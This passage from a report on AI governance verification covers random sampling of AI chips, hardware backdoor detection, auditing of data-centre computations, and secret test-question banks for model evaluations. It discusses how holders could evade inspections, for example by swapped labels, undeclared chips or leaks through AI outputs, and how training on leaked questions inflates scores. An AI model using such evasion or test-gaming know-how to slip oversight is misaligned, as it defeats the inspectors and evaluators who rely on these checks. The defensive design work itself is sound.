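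The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) has a simpler version for audits, in which the auditor can draw a second sample before deciding and accepts the result if the total defects in both samples stay within a limit. The standard also lets an auditor who has more trust in the other party draw fewer items. This suits a buyer with a regular supplier, but a holder that intends to cheat could behave well for a few years to qualify for the smaller sample.

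The inspector has to announce the rule for when to stop sampling, whatever it is, before the first draw. Someone who repeats an ordinary fixed-size test after every few items, and stops when the result is the one they want, will be wrong more often than the test's stated error rate. One rule in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* counts suspicious windows and produced only two false alarms in 2,000 day-long runs without training, but it requires the observer to fix the length of observation in advance. In a public draw, one random value can determine the whole order of selection, so the holder can work out which chips come next if the audit continues. The stock therefore has to stay sealed until the last chip is taken out, or the inspector needs a new random value for each stage.

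### What deters a cheat

A sample too small to make detection likely may still make cheating a bad bet. If a cheat gains *G* when it escapes and loses *R* when the inspector catches it, and the chance of being caught is *p*, it makes (1 − *p*)*G* − *pR* on average. This is zero or less when

*p* ≥ *G*/(*G* + *R*)

Karamuk and colleagues use this condition to link audit rates to penalties. If the chance of detection, *p*, is 10%, the loss must be at least nine times the gain, as mentioned earlier. At 5% it must be at least nineteen times the gain, and at 95% a nineteenth of the gain is enough. A sample of 300 has about a 3% chance of detecting a holder with ten altered chips, so the loss would have to be about 33 times the gain.

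The condition assumes that the cheater is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about the average outcome. Karamuk and colleagues state this assumption but do not test it. The condition is stricter than necessary for a cautious company. Suppose a company is worth $100 million, could gain $10 million by cheating, and faces a 10% chance of detection. Under the formula, deterring it takes a loss of $90 million. In a standard economic model of caution, where each doubling of the company's wealth is worth the same to it, a loss of about $58 million would be enough.

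The condition is too lenient for a company with little to lose. A company worth only twice what it stands to gain cannot lose nine times the gain, whatever penalty the law sets, so *p* must be at least a third to deter it. The required probability also rises if obeying the rules is itself harmful. If a developer or a state expects to lose *L* by keeping the rules, because a rival will overtake it, *p* must be at least (*G* + *L*)/(*G* + *R*). When *R* is nine times the gain and *L* is four times the gain, that is 50%, so a 10% chance of detection would not deter such a developer or state.

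A cheat may also treat a 3% chance of being caught as zero, in which case no penalty will deter it. Karamuk and colleagues note that, in practice, deterrence depends on the certainty of detection as well as the size of the sanction. An inspector who does not know how the holder feels about risk should therefore prefer a larger sample to a larger threatened penalty, especially if the holder is a state that is hard to fine.

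### Shavit's samples for large training runs

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) calculated how many chips inspectors would have to examine to enforce rules on large training runs. (Chinchilla is a language model DeepMind trained in 2022.) In his scheme, each chip saves a fingerprint of the model weights in its memory at random moments. Inspectors draw chips from a register of owners, and one fingerprint from a forbidden run is enough to expose it. Chips that took part in the run correspond to altered chips.

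Let *H* be the number of operations in the run and *a* the number that one chip performs in a day. A run that lasts *T* days needs at least *H*/(*aT*) chips, out of the *C* that the holder owns. If a chip saves *f* fingerprints a day on average, it will have saved at least one in an inspection period of *T*ₘ days with probability 1 − e^(−*fT*ₘ). To catch the run with probability *p*, the inspector must draw *s* chips in each period, where

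*s* ≥ [log(1 − *p*) / log(1 − (*H*/(*aTC*)) × (1 − e^(−*fT*ₘ)))] × *T*ₘ/*T*

The bracketed part is the shortcut above, with *k*/*N* replaced by the share of chips that are both involved and marked. The last factor spreads the draws over the inspection periods within the run.

Shavit assumes an Nvidia H100 chip performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, one fingerprint every ten days, and a 90% chance of detection. The caption of his table lists *T* as 30 days, but the figures in the table fit a one-year run with inspections every 30 days.

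| Training run | Operations | H100s needed for one year | Samples a year from 100,000 chips | Samples a year from 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 10 | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| PaLM | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 82 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| Projected model, 280 billion parameters | 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 314 | 771 | 77,200 |
| Projected model, 1 trillion parameters | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 4,030 | 60 | 6,020 |

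In all these figures, the number of samples a year is about 2.4 times the number of such runs that the whole stock could complete in a year. The length of the run doesn't affect this number, because a holder that uses half as many chips for twice as long faces twice as many inspections. Shavit found that stretching a run even a hundredfold lowers the chance of detection by less than 5%. Spreading the run over more chips for a shorter time raises that chance.

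Several owners could each lend a few chips to a joint run, so Shavit suggests that an international inspector treat the world's chips as one stock. For 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, he estimated that catching a run of 10²⁵ operations would take 232,000 samples a year. At 1,000 chips per inspector a year, that would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, estimated that direct inspection costs would be similar to or lower than those states accept for nuclear safeguards.

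Some of Shavit's assumptions favour the holder and others favour the inspector. He assumes that training uses every chip at full speed. Real runs are less efficient, so they need more chips and are easier to catch. But the guarantee covers only runs of at least twice the limit, because a fingerprint from before the run crosses the limit is not evidence of a violation. Inspectors must also be able to tell a genuine training record from a forged one, and Shavit leaves this problem open. If they recognised only half of the forgeries, they would need a sample about twice as large.

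The world's stock of chips has since passed the 10 million he projected. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) counts 20.2 million AI chips produced. If all of them were in use and as fast as an H100, catching a run of 10²⁵ operations would take about 154,000 samples a year. Catching a run of 10²⁶, the threshold in the Illinois law, would take about 15,400. A cluster of 100,000 chips would make up half a percent of the world's stock. If it spent a month or more on one forbidden run, a single round of about 490 draws would catch it 90% of the time.

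Larger clusters therefore make the largest runs easier to catch, but enforcing a fixed limit takes more samples with every new chip. Chips three times as fast would triple the 15,400 samples required, because the same number of chips could complete three times as many runs. Better algorithms add to the problem by letting developers reach the same capability with a smaller run.

Inspectors can draw only from chips they know about. *How to Catch a GPU* finds that 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips can be traced to the company that owns them, and predicts that further tracing would leave on the order of a million unaccounted for. Hiding that many in one place would be difficult, but a million H100s running at full speed could perform 10²⁶ operations in a little over a day.

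## Proposals for random inspection of AI chips

Inspectors are most likely to get a complete list of chips at the factory, where the chips are all in one place and none has yet handled a customer's data. Once sold, the chips spread over many buildings, and inspectors have to find them again before they can sample any. Sampling later can catch tampering that happens after the chips leave the factory, but inspectors then have to avoid exposing the operator's secrets.

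### At the factory

Aarne and Petrie propose making several random draws before any customer takes delivery of AI chips with a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. A flexHEG adds a small second chip, the guarantee processor, to each AI chip and protects both with a tamper-resistant casing. The guarantee processor can report what the AI chip is doing or stop it from breaking agreed rules. Rival states could rely on those reports only if each believed that the factory had built every device to the agreed design.

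The factory would send each new guarantee processor to a testing facility chosen at random. Every processor would be tested, so the random draw decides only which facility tests it. This prevents someone who has altered a few processors and bribed one facility from sending the altered processors to that facility. With five facilities, a single altered processor would reach the bribed facility a fifth of the time, but three altered processors would all reach it less than 1% of the time.

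When the devices are finished, inspectors would draw about one in 1,000 for extensive testing. They would check that each device behaves as specified, feed it random inputs, tamper with it to see whether it disables itself, and image the chip to compare it with the design. The other devices would go to customers at random, so that a buyer who knew of a bad batch could not choose it. Security researchers could also obtain randomly selected devices to attack.

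Other precautions do not depend on chance. The factory's machines might be unable to make any other design without an international representative's approval, and cameras and staff from each bloc would watch the production line. Aarne and Petrie think it would be extremely difficult to compromise even a small number of chips, because an attacker would have to compromise several machines unnoticed, corrupt the random assignment, control the right testing facility and still escape the final sample. A public randomness beacon would make the assignment harder to corrupt, because each state could work out for itself where every device should have gone.

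### One device in a thousand

By the method described earlier, a sample of one in 1,000 has a 63% chance of including at least one device from a compromised batch of 1,000. (Aarne and Petrie's footnote mislabels this as the chance of including none.) The result depends heavily on the size of the batch:

| Compromised devices | Sample of 1 in 1,000 includes one | Sample of 1 in 100 includes one |
|---|---|---|
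| 1 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 10 | 1% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 63% | almost certain |
| 3,000 | 95% | almost certain |

Whether 63% is enough depends on what the attacker wants the devices for. Aarne and Petrie expect that secretly developing a model would take many compromised chips, and that a few would be enough to begin smaller violations such as fine-tuning. Stealing a powerful model may take only one. The sample could therefore deter secret training, but it does little to prevent theft.

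The 63% chance also depends on every sampled device getting the full examination. Aarne and Petrie suggest that inspectors could save money by reserving the most thorough imaging for some of the sampled devices. If inspectors imaged one in ten, and only that imaging could reveal the alteration, their chance of catching the batch of 1,000 would fall below 10%.

Tripling the sample would raise the chance of catching that batch to 95%, but a factory that makes a million devices a year would then give up about 3,000 of them instead of 1,000. No affordable sample is likely to catch a single compromised device.

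Random allocation to customers is a better defence against an attacker with a particular target. Suppose the attacker has compromised one device out of a million and wants it to reach a particular company's data centre. If the company buys 100,000 devices, random allocation gives the compromised one a 10% chance of going there. Compromising more devices improves the attacker's odds but also raises the risk that the sample will include one. With about 45 compromised devices, there is about a 95% chance that at least one reaches the target and the sample misses them all. The two random draws therefore can't stop an attacker who can compromise a few dozen devices. Only the cameras, the tests on every device and the other precautions could do that.

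### In the data centre

Factory checks also can't prevent somebody from altering a clean chip later, in a server room. In 2023 Baker sketched inspections that might catch this. An international body would keep a register of AI chips, each with a unique identifier. Inspectors would arrive at short notice and at unpredictable times, and randomly select identifiers registered at the site. The operator would have to give them access to those chips to check them for tampering. Video cameras and information from staff could also reveal tampering.

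An operator could try to avoid inspection by claiming that the chips had left for another site the day before. Baker suggests requiring every site to keep each chip for a minimum period after receiving it. He would also have inspectors look for unregistered chips by counting the chips in the server rooms, reading some of the identifiers, and searching rooms that supposedly contain no chips. Other inspectors would watch the exits so that nobody could move chips out before the search.

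Baker also estimated the workload for an extreme case, a world with 2.5 billion AI chips in which a serious violation would require using 10,000 to 100,000 of them for a year. Inspectors would need to examine between 58,000 and 580,000 chips a year to have a 90% chance of drawing at least one of those used in the violation. By his rough estimate, IAEA inspectors examine about 140,000 items a year when they take inventory at nuclear facilities, and check 25,000 seals.

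Inspections would interrupt computing only slightly. Baker assumed that examining one chip would put 100 chips out of use for a day, perhaps because the inspectors have to shut down the surrounding servers. On that assumption, the operator of a data centre with 100,000 chips would lose about 0.08% of a year's computing if inspectors examined a random sample of 298.

It is less clear what inspectors would do with a chip once they reached it. Baker says states still need secure, affordable ways to check hardware without exposing the operator's secrets. A flexHEG device would make inspection easier, because inspectors could look for damage to its casing. Aarne and Petrie propose random visits to check that the registered owner still has each device and that nobody has tampered with it. The device could also log when it was switched on and off, and the owner would have to explain any gaps, because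 anyone who wants to open it will probably switch it off first.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres. Only a few companies make the chips, whereas a training run may be spread over many sites that each look unimportant. Inspectors would locate the chips either in data centres or as they leave the fabrication plant, and monitor them from then on. Visits, counts and cameras could begin immediately if governments allowed them.

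Alternatively, chips could report their own locations by responding to servers around the world that time their replies. This would probably require newly made chips, and inspectors would need to know that each one left the factory with the right mechanism and adequate protection against tampering. Checking a sample at the factory could provide some of that assurance. The method also relies on a secret key inside each chip, and anyone who extracted it could make another machine respond in the chip's place.

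A factory record could help detect swapped labels, where a technician hands over a clean chip bearing an altered chip's serial number. Many chips contain an electronic identifier that is hard to change. Cankaya, in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, suggests checking these identifiers against the archives of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips. Despite the confident title, the argument depends on TSMC having kept such an archive. Each company that handles a chip could also sign a record of its identifier, creating a trail from the factory to the server. A matching identifier would show that the chip presented is the one the inspector selected, but not that it is unaltered.

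### What an examination can reveal

The cheapest examination is a functional test, in which the inspector runs the chip on many inputs and checks the outputs. The test does not destroy the chip, and chipmakers already use it to find manufacturing faults. But nobody can try every input, so the test can easily miss Tolk's hidden switch.

Silicon lets some infrared light through, so a camera can photograph a chip's circuits from behind without anyone having to make the chip misbehave. The picture is too coarse to show individual transistors. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, a set of workshop notes on a forum run by the blockchain research group Flashbots, mentions combining such pictures with scan chains. These are test circuits that let engineers set and read a chip's internal memory cells, so they can supply some of the detail the picture lacks.

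X-rays reveal much more. Levi and Aeppli (2022) describe ptychography in *The Naked Chip*. In this technique, a computer reconstructs an object from the patterns X-rays make after passing through it. They first tried it on part of a 22-nanometre Intel processor and obtained a detailed three-dimensional picture of the wiring. USC Viterbi's *Researchers demonstrate 3D x-ray imaging of integrated circuits* reports that a later version reached a resolution of 4 nanometres, again without destroying the chip. The X-rays come from a synchrotron, a particle accelerator the size of a large building, so somebody has to take the chip there and guard it on the way.

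The most thorough traditional method is to take the chip apart. Technicians remove the packaging, strip the chip one layer at a time and photograph each layer with an electron microscope. Software then compares the photographs with the intended layout. A reply to the Flashbots notes quotes Puschner and colleagues, who used this method on four generations of chips. They considered X-rays more promising than this slow process, but thought the X-ray research was still at an early stage.

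Levi and Aeppli claim that their X-rays can reveal any malicious alteration or trade secret in a chip. Revealing trade secrets is a drawback for an inspector, because a scan for backdoors also exposes the chip's design, which belongs to the chipmaker and not to the operator whose data centre is under inspection. The chipmaker therefore has to agree to the scan, or it has to take place somewhere that discloses only whether the chip matched.

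A chip that survives scanning may still be unfit to return to service. If the operator relied on a secret key stored in the chip, that key may have been exposed while the chip was in an outside laboratory. The operator would then need to replace the key, if the design allows that, or discard the chip. Non-destructive imaging may therefore save fewer chips than its name suggests, though it would still leave an intact chip for a second laboratory to examine.

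Some alterations to a chip don't show up even in a perfect picture of its wiring. Chipmakers give parts of the silicon their electrical properties by adding traces of other elements, called dopants. Researchers have shown that changing the dopants can sabotage a circuit without adding a component or moving a wire. This change is nearly impossible to see, even with an electron microscope.

*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026), a survey by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, traces possible attacks from design through manufacturing and finds that no single countermeasure gives enough protection. It recommends combining several and reserving the strongest assurance for the chips whose compromise would do most harm. Neutral verification bodies and ways of sharing data without exposing trade secrets could help with the industry's secrecy. Combining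 countermeasures seems more realistic than waiting for a better microscope because the attacks differ so much. Opening the package would expose a substituted chip but would not protect against a malicious component that the designers had bought in good faith.

Baker and colleagues likewise outline options for detecting backdoors at scale, but warn that insecure AI chips may have to be replaced. An update can often repair faulty software, but it can't remove an unwanted circuit. If an inspector finds the same backdoor in three sampled chips, the whole data centre may therefore need new hardware.

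### Altered chips planted as a test

An inspector who reports 298 clean chips may have examined them badly, or not at all, and others can't easily check once the chips are in pieces. The participants in the Flashbots workshop tried to design a protocol to address this problem. They were interested in chips that keep a computation secret from the computer's owner, and wanted customers to have better evidence than the manufacturer's word that the chips are sound. Having a buyer order spare chips and open a few isn't enough, because the buyer may be colluding with the manufacturer and must also convince its own customers.

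In their outline, the manufacturer registers every chip in a batch on a blockchain, which serves as a public record. It also registers some chips that it has altered on purpose, and publishes a commitment to the list of those chips. A randomness beacon selects chips for the laboratory to examine. Anyone who suspects a particular chip can also have it examined by putting down a deposit. The laboratory publishes its results, the manufacturer reveals which chips it had altered, and a second random draw assigns the remaining chips to buyers. A laboratory that reports every chip clean without examining them will be caught if its sample included an altered one.

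The notes leave two cases unresolved. If the laboratory passes a planted chip, it may have been careless, but the manufacturer may also have listed an ordinary chip as altered to discredit the laboratory. If the laboratory reports tampering in a chip that isn't on the list, it may have found a real backdoor or made one up. In both cases, the chip that could show which explanation is true may no longer exist. Even if the laboratory keeps the remains, it may be unable to prove which chip they came from, because a chip usually proves its identity with secrets it can use only while it works.

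The participants considered stopping the dismantling halfway to preserve evidence, marking the hardware so that fragments remain identifiable, and examining chips in public, much as some election recounts are held in public. Public examination seems the most useful because it addresses both unresolved cases. Witnesses could watch the chip being opened and see the same images as the technicians, but they would still need enough expertise to recognise an alteration.

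Planting altered chips in the stock is also inefficient. The manufacturer would have to alter about 1,000 of 100,000 chips for a random sample of 298 to have a 95% chance of including one. Having a third party slip a few altered chips into the sample after the draw would be much cheaper. If five were planted, a laboratory that recognises only half of all alterations would miss all of them about 3% of the time.

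Such a test shows only how well the laboratory finds the kinds of alteration that somebody thought to plant. It also requires the manufacturer to make altered chips, which, according to the notes, could create new opportunities for attack. A manufacturer caught with a backdoored chip could claim it was meant for the test, so the commitment has to come before the draw, and the manufacturer must account for every planted chip afterwards.

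### What the sample costs

Destroying 298 of 100,000 chips costs the holder 0.3% of what it paid for all of them. Baker's estimates assume a deliberately low price of $1,000 per chip, which would make the loss about $298,000. Leading data-centre accelerators cost far more. At an illustrative $30,000 each, the loss would be about $9 million, before laboratory fees.

A company that has spent $3 billion on chips could bear that loss once a year, but monthly inspections would use up about 3.6% of its stock annually. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of ten altered chips, inspectors would have to destroy nearly 26,000 chips, worth more than $770 million at the same price. Destructive inspection is therefore practical only against large-scale tampering. Inspectors could check more chips for the same money by X-raying most of the sample and dismantling only the chips that look suspicious,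 plus a few that don't.

### Sampling computations instead of chips

Another approach is to check what the chips computed rather than try to prove that they are clean. The inspector reruns a random sample of the recorded computations, years later if necessary, provided the holder has kept the data.

Cankaya and colleagues propose putting monitoring devices on every cable that connects a data centre to the outside world. The devices hash all traffic and send the inspector only the hashes, which serve the same purpose as a published list of serial numbers. The holder keeps the data. The inspector later picks some of the hashes at random, and the holder must supply the matching data to a secure facility, where computers rerun the work and check it against what the holder declared.

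The holder might fear that the inspector's device will send home more than hashes. The designers therefore fit passive splitters at the crucial points. These are pieces of glass fibre that divide a beam of light so that each side gets a copy. The holder calculates the hashes itself and compares them with what the device sent. Each side has to trust only its own processors. Aarne and Petrie had suggested something similar for flexHEGs, with a guarantee processor from each bloc and a device that locks if the two processors' outputs differ. But both blocs would still have to trust the casing that protects the comparison.

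*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft by Cankaya for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, develops this into a complete system. The institute is a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. The secure facility would be inside the holder's data centre and contain computers from both sides. Each side's computers would rerun the sampled work, and no finding would leave the room unless they agreed. A holder that couldn't produce data matching a hash would fail immediately. If the data matched but the rerun gave a different result, the parties would investigate, because the cause could be a false declaration or a technical fault.

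In the draft, Cankaya is much less willing to trust chips than Aarne and Petrie are. He would treat any chip that the relying party did not make in its own country as untrusted, even after an inspection. He points out that arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that two rivals could both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Aarne and Petrie believe that, given enough time, detailed international review or a jointly developed new design could provide a high degree of assurance. Ilhan and colleagues' findings support Cankaya's doubts about relying on any single check, but they don't show that a combination of checks must fail.

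Random inspection of hardware has a smaller role in Cankaya's system, and the hardware is simpler. The splitters contain no circuits that could hide a program, and an inspector can examine them under a microscope. Cankaya wants inspectors to check a random sample of them from time to time. If that means breaking them open, he would make them easy to replace, so that an inspector could take one to a laboratory at short notice. The Los Alamos method suits such simple parts much better than it suits an accelerator.

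### How many records to check

Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of detecting misreporting in 0.1% of records, however much data the facility handles. This is the same calculation as for chips, and it has the same weakness when a holder needs to hide only a fixed amount of work. In a data centre that produces 100 million records, 0.1% is 100,000. A holder that needed to falsify only 1,000 would escape detection by 3,200 checks about 97% of the time.

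Raising the chance of detection to 95% would take about 299,000 checks. That is 0.3% of the records, the same share as in the chip audit, because in both cases the inspector is looking for 1,000 bad items. Destroying 0.3% of a data centre's chips every month would be a serious expense, but rerunning 0.3% of its work would take a cluster a few thousandths the size of the data centre, provided the records are similar in size to one another.

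More checks also produce more false alarms. If an honest record failed to reproduce one time in 10,000, then 3,200 checks would produce at least one false alarm in more than a quarter of audits. An honest record can fail to reproduce because AI computations can give slightly different results when the same numbers are added in a different order. Cankaya and colleagues report that many systems already reproduce their outputs exactly when the hardware, software and grouping of requests are the same. The holder would have to log those details for every computation. The researchers also want tests beforehand to find the typical causes of false alarms, and an agreed procedure for investigating them, because an audit deters cheating less if a cheat can blame every mismatch on a malfunction.

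The method can confirm only what passes through the monitored cables, and Cankaya and colleagues assume that guards and sensors prevent any other connection to the outside. They acknowledge that a holder could still leak some information past their device, and they consider leaks through the AI system's own outputs the hardest to prevent.

The record-based approach could not monitor a data centre that inspectors don't know about. A commenter on *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an online version of Cankaya's draft, objected that the system needs at least a trusted way to track chips, since a government and its companies could build data centres without the inspector's knowledge. The reply calls the problem very important but out of scope, because it is more political than technical. The approach therefore can't replace the chip register or Baker's searches for undeclared chips,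 though inspectors would not have to certify the inside of every chip they find.

### What exists and what is still on paper

Methods for examining chips are the most developed part of these proposals. Factories test chips routinely, laboratories have taken modern chips apart, and X-ray researchers have demonstrated their technique on real chips. Baker and colleagues listed matching a scan to the design code as an open problem, and it remains one.

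Many AI chips already have some of the security features that inspectors might rely on, including checks that a chip starts up with approved software. But Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around both built-in features and external monitors until much more research is done. The full flexHEG production scheme is a proposal. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips, but they thought that most verification methods needed years of development.

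Baker described his inspection system to show that methods from nuclear arms control could work for chips, not to recommend a policy. The Flashbots participants wrote that they had not arrived at a protocol. Cankaya presents a draft system and asks readers to find mistakes in it.

Cankaya and colleagues have designed their monitoring device in detail but say it still needs testing in practice. Their software simulation handled about 39 million bits a second, whereas a typical connection at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion. Other engineers have built equipment that cleans network traffic at that speed, so closing the gap may be mostly an engineering problem. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, and that the first trial would need only one AI server, one monitoring device and one server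 to check the results.

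## Drawing test questions at random from a large bank

Rerunning a sample of old computations can show whether a data centre did the work its operator declared, but not what an AI model can do. To find that out, an examiner has to give the model questions. Ideally, the examiner draws a new set from a large bank for each test, so that the developer can't prepare the model for only the questions it will face.

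Drawing questions at random protects a test only while most of the bank stays secret. A company that can't predict which chips will be inspected may bring all of them into compliance, which is what the inspector wants, but a developer that trains its model to recite the answers to the whole bank makes the test worthless.

Developers can also spoil a test by accident, since published questions and answers can end up in the text that models train on. Writing new questions helps, but *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) cautions that a recent publication date alone does not show that a test set is uncontaminated. *LLMEval-Fair* (2025) describes a private bank of more than 220,000 questions based on examinations at Chinese universities. The examiners draw a new sample from it for each evaluation. They turned each multiple-choice question with *n* options into *n* fill-in-the-blank questions, so a developer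 that has seen one original could probably answer several variants, and the bank's security therefore depends on the number of originals.

### When questions are equivalent

Testing one chip gives good evidence about an identical chip, but a second identical question only repeats the first. Different test questions are equivalent if they cover the same subject, are equally difficult and use the same scoring. Scoring matters because a model that guesses will get about a quarter of four-option questions right, but almost none that require a written answer.

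Test designers measure difficulty with item response theory, which gives each question a curve showing how the chance of a right answer rises with ability. Antal, Erős and Imre (2010), in *Computerized adaptive testing*, use this version:

*P*(*θ*) = *c* + (1 − *c*) / (1 + e^(−1.7*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *θ* is the test taker's ability, usually between −3 and 3, and *b* is the question's difficulty on the same scale. The discrimination, *a*, measures how sharply the question separates stronger test takers from weaker ones, and *c* is the chance of guessing correctly. For a question with *a* = 1, *b* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.1, a test taker of ability −0.5 has a 24% chance of answering correctly. This rises to 55% at ability 0.5 and 86% at ability 1.5. If two questions on the same subject have the same three numbers, a test taker's expected score is the same whichever one is drawn.

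Estimating these numbers, called calibration, takes many real answers. Antal and colleagues didn't have enough, so a tutor assigned each question one of five difficulty levels. They later compared these levels with the share of students who got each question wrong at the first attempt. The averages were close, at 0.60 and 0.62, but the two measures differed clearly for very easy and very hard questions.

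Human answers may also be a poor guide to which questions are difficult for an AI model. In *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) warn that tests developed for people may not be reliable or valid for AI. For example, reversing the order of the questions in a personality questionnaire can substantially change a language model's responses. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) therefore calibrates questions on the answers of a large group of models. Calibrating a secret bank this way reveals its questions to some developers, because many models run on their developers' own computers.

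### Why stratified draws are fairer

Suppose a bank has 10,000 questions, half easy and half hard, and a model gets 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones right. Its true score on the bank is 60%. A simple random draw of 200 questions will include 100 easy ones on average, but 93 or 107 would not be unusual. Each easy question that replaces a hard one raises the expected score by 0.3 percentage points. A model given 107 easy questions therefore has an advantage of about four points over an equally good model given 93.

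A stratified draw of exactly 100 easy and 100 hard questions removes this advantage. It also reduces the standard error, the typical distance between a model's score on the test and its true score, from about 3.5 points to 2.7. A simple draw would need 320 questions to be as precise. *Rank-Reliable Teacher-Guided Fitness Approximation for Expensive Evolutionary Optimization* (2026) gives the general result that, for a fixed model, sampling each category in proportion to its size is never less precise than a simple draw of the same number of questions. The gain depends on how much the model's results differ between categories, so it helps to sort the bank by difficulty as well as subject, as *CleanScore* (2026) recommends.

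Luck still affects scores on stratified tests. If two models take separate tests, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about 3.9 points, so a four-point lead is weak evidence that one is better. Giving both models the same questions makes the comparison fairer, but they have to take the test at about the same time, or the second model's developer may have heard the questions beforehand.

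An examiner can gain precision by taking extra questions from the categories where a model's results vary most. *ReLE* (2026) finds those categories by first trying 5% of the questions in each one. In a bank of 10,000 questions, this trial would use 500, more than the test itself. *CleanScore* also requires the examiner to decide how many questions to take from each category using such a trial and not the final results, which prevents anyone from adjusting those numbers to get a better score.

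### What a leak is worth

If a fraction *ℓ* of the bank has leaked, and the model answers every leaked question correctly, a model with a true score of *p* can expect to score

*p* + (1 − *p*)*ℓ*

The leak helps only with questions the model would otherwise have got wrong. For a model that truly scores 60% and a random test of 200 questions from a bank of 10,000, the expected scores are:

| Share of the bank leaked | Leaked questions in an average test | Expected score |
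|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 60% |
| 2% | 4 | 60.8% |
| 5% | 10 | 62% |
| 25% | 50 | 70% |
| 50% | 100 | 80% |
| All | 200 | 100% |

A developer that obtains 200 questions from the bank gains less than one point on average, whereas its model would score 100% if those 200 questions were the whole of a fixed test. A leak of 5% of the bank adds two points, well below the standard error of about 3.5 points. The advantage grows in proportion to the leak, and drawing questions at random provides no protection once the whole bank has leaked.

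Two points is less than the standard error, but it can make a large difference if there is a pass mark. With a pass mark of 65%, a model that truly scores 60% has about an 8% chance of passing by luck, and a 5% leak raises this to about 21%. A longer test would reduce the role of luck but would not remove the two-point gain from the leak. Retakes can help a developer even more than the leak does. With five fresh draws and no leak, the model would pass at least once about a third of the time. The rule against redrawing in chip audits therefore applies to tests as well.

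An examiner can't detect a small leak from the score alone, because nobody knows what the model would have scored without it. Comparing results on old and new questions reveals more. If a model that would normally score about 60% has memorised every question from earlier tests, it will get all of those right but still only about 60% of equally difficult new ones. With 200 of each, that 40-point gap would be unmistakable. This only works if the examiner can establish that the new questions are equally difficult without showing them to the developer.

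### How a bank wears out

Even if nobody leaks anything, testing itself reveals the questions. A developer that runs its model on its own computers can record everything the examiner asks and work out the answers later. Each test of 200 questions shows it 2% of the bank. After *t* independent draws it has seen a fraction of

1 − 0.98^*t*

which is 18% after ten tests, 51% after 35 and 87% after 100. A model that truly scores 60% could then expect to score about 67%, 80% and 95%.

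The most reliable remedy is to retire every question after one use. The bank then lasts for 50 tests, after which the examiner needs 200 new questions for each test. Duolingo now produces new questions for its online English exam much faster by generating them with AI. People review the questions for quality and bias, and the company calibrates them in a pilot before using them in real tests.

Duolingo expects to use questions more than once and keeps track of how quickly its bank is wearing out. von Davier, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Analytics for Quality Assurance for Item Pools (AQuAP)*, describe the measure it uses, called effective bank size:

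effective bank size = questions of one type in the bank / questions of that type in each test

For high-stakes tests, they recommend a bank with at least 20 times as many questions as each test, and they call a bank with more than 50 times as many robust. *S2A3* (2026) reports that each session of Duolingo's exam includes 18 questions asking whether a word is real, so Duolingo would need at least 360 of these. The ratio of bank size to test size is the largest number of tests possible without repeating a question. Random draws will normally repeat some much sooner, since two random tests of 200 questions from a bank of 10,000 share four on average.

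The bank of 10,000 has an effective size of exactly 50, which is close to robust by Duolingo's standard, but the same developer would have seen half of it after 35 tests. A developer can store every question and train its next model on all of them, whereas a person remembers only some of the questions from an exam and may never meet the next candidate. Duolingo's thresholds are therefore probably too low for testing AI, unless the examiner can keep the developer from seeing the questions.

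Uneven use wears out a bank faster. Von Davier and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the effective size by a factor between 0 and 1:

(1/*n*) × exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ)

where *n* is the number of questions in the bank and *p*ᵢ is the share of all uses that goes to question *i*. If every question comes up equally often, the factor is 1. If an examiner uses only a quarter of the bank, and uses that quarter evenly, the factor is 0.25, so an effective size of 40 falls to 10.

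Adaptive tests often cause such uneven use. After each answer, the program updates its estimate of the test taker's ability and chooses the question that will improve the estimate the most, usually one that the test taker has about an even chance of getting right. This can make a test much shorter. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that 50 questions out of 37,682 were enough for a reliable estimate of a model's ability. But test takers of similar ability tend to get the same questions, and *Bayesian model-averaging stochastic item selection for adaptive testing* (2025) warns that they can memorise and share them.

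Exposure limits reduce the problem. Von Davier and colleagues say a common limit for high-stakes exams is that no question should appear in more than about 20% of tests. The Sympson-Hetter method helps keep to this limit by using a popular question only with a certain probability after the program has chosen it. The *Survey of Computerized Adaptive Testing* (2024) notes that this may not bring neglected questions into use. Another method is to choose randomly among the ten most informative questions instead of always taking the most informative one. Antal and colleagues simulated this with 171 questions and 100 test takers, and the standard deviation of how often each question appeared fell only from 17.7 to 14.8. A simple random draw spreads use evenly without these measures, but needs more questions to be equally precise.

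Examiners can also look for individual questions that are no longer reliable. Von Davier and colleagues suggest watching for changes in a question's difficulty and in the time people take to answer it. *Item Quality Control in Educational Testing* (2020) simulates a bank of 500 questions in which the examiner replaces each suspicious question with a new one. When AI models take the test, every question seems to get easier as the models improve, so an examiner should look for questions that get easier faster than others of the same kind.

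### A test set chosen by lottery

Instead of keeping a bank secret, the parties can make everything public but leave the questions undecided until the developer can no longer change the model. Couteau and colleagues propose doing this with a generator, a program that turns random numbers into test questions:

1. The developer and the auditors fix the model, the generator, the rules for judging answers and the number of questions. They also choose a future lottery and agree how its result will supply the random numbers.
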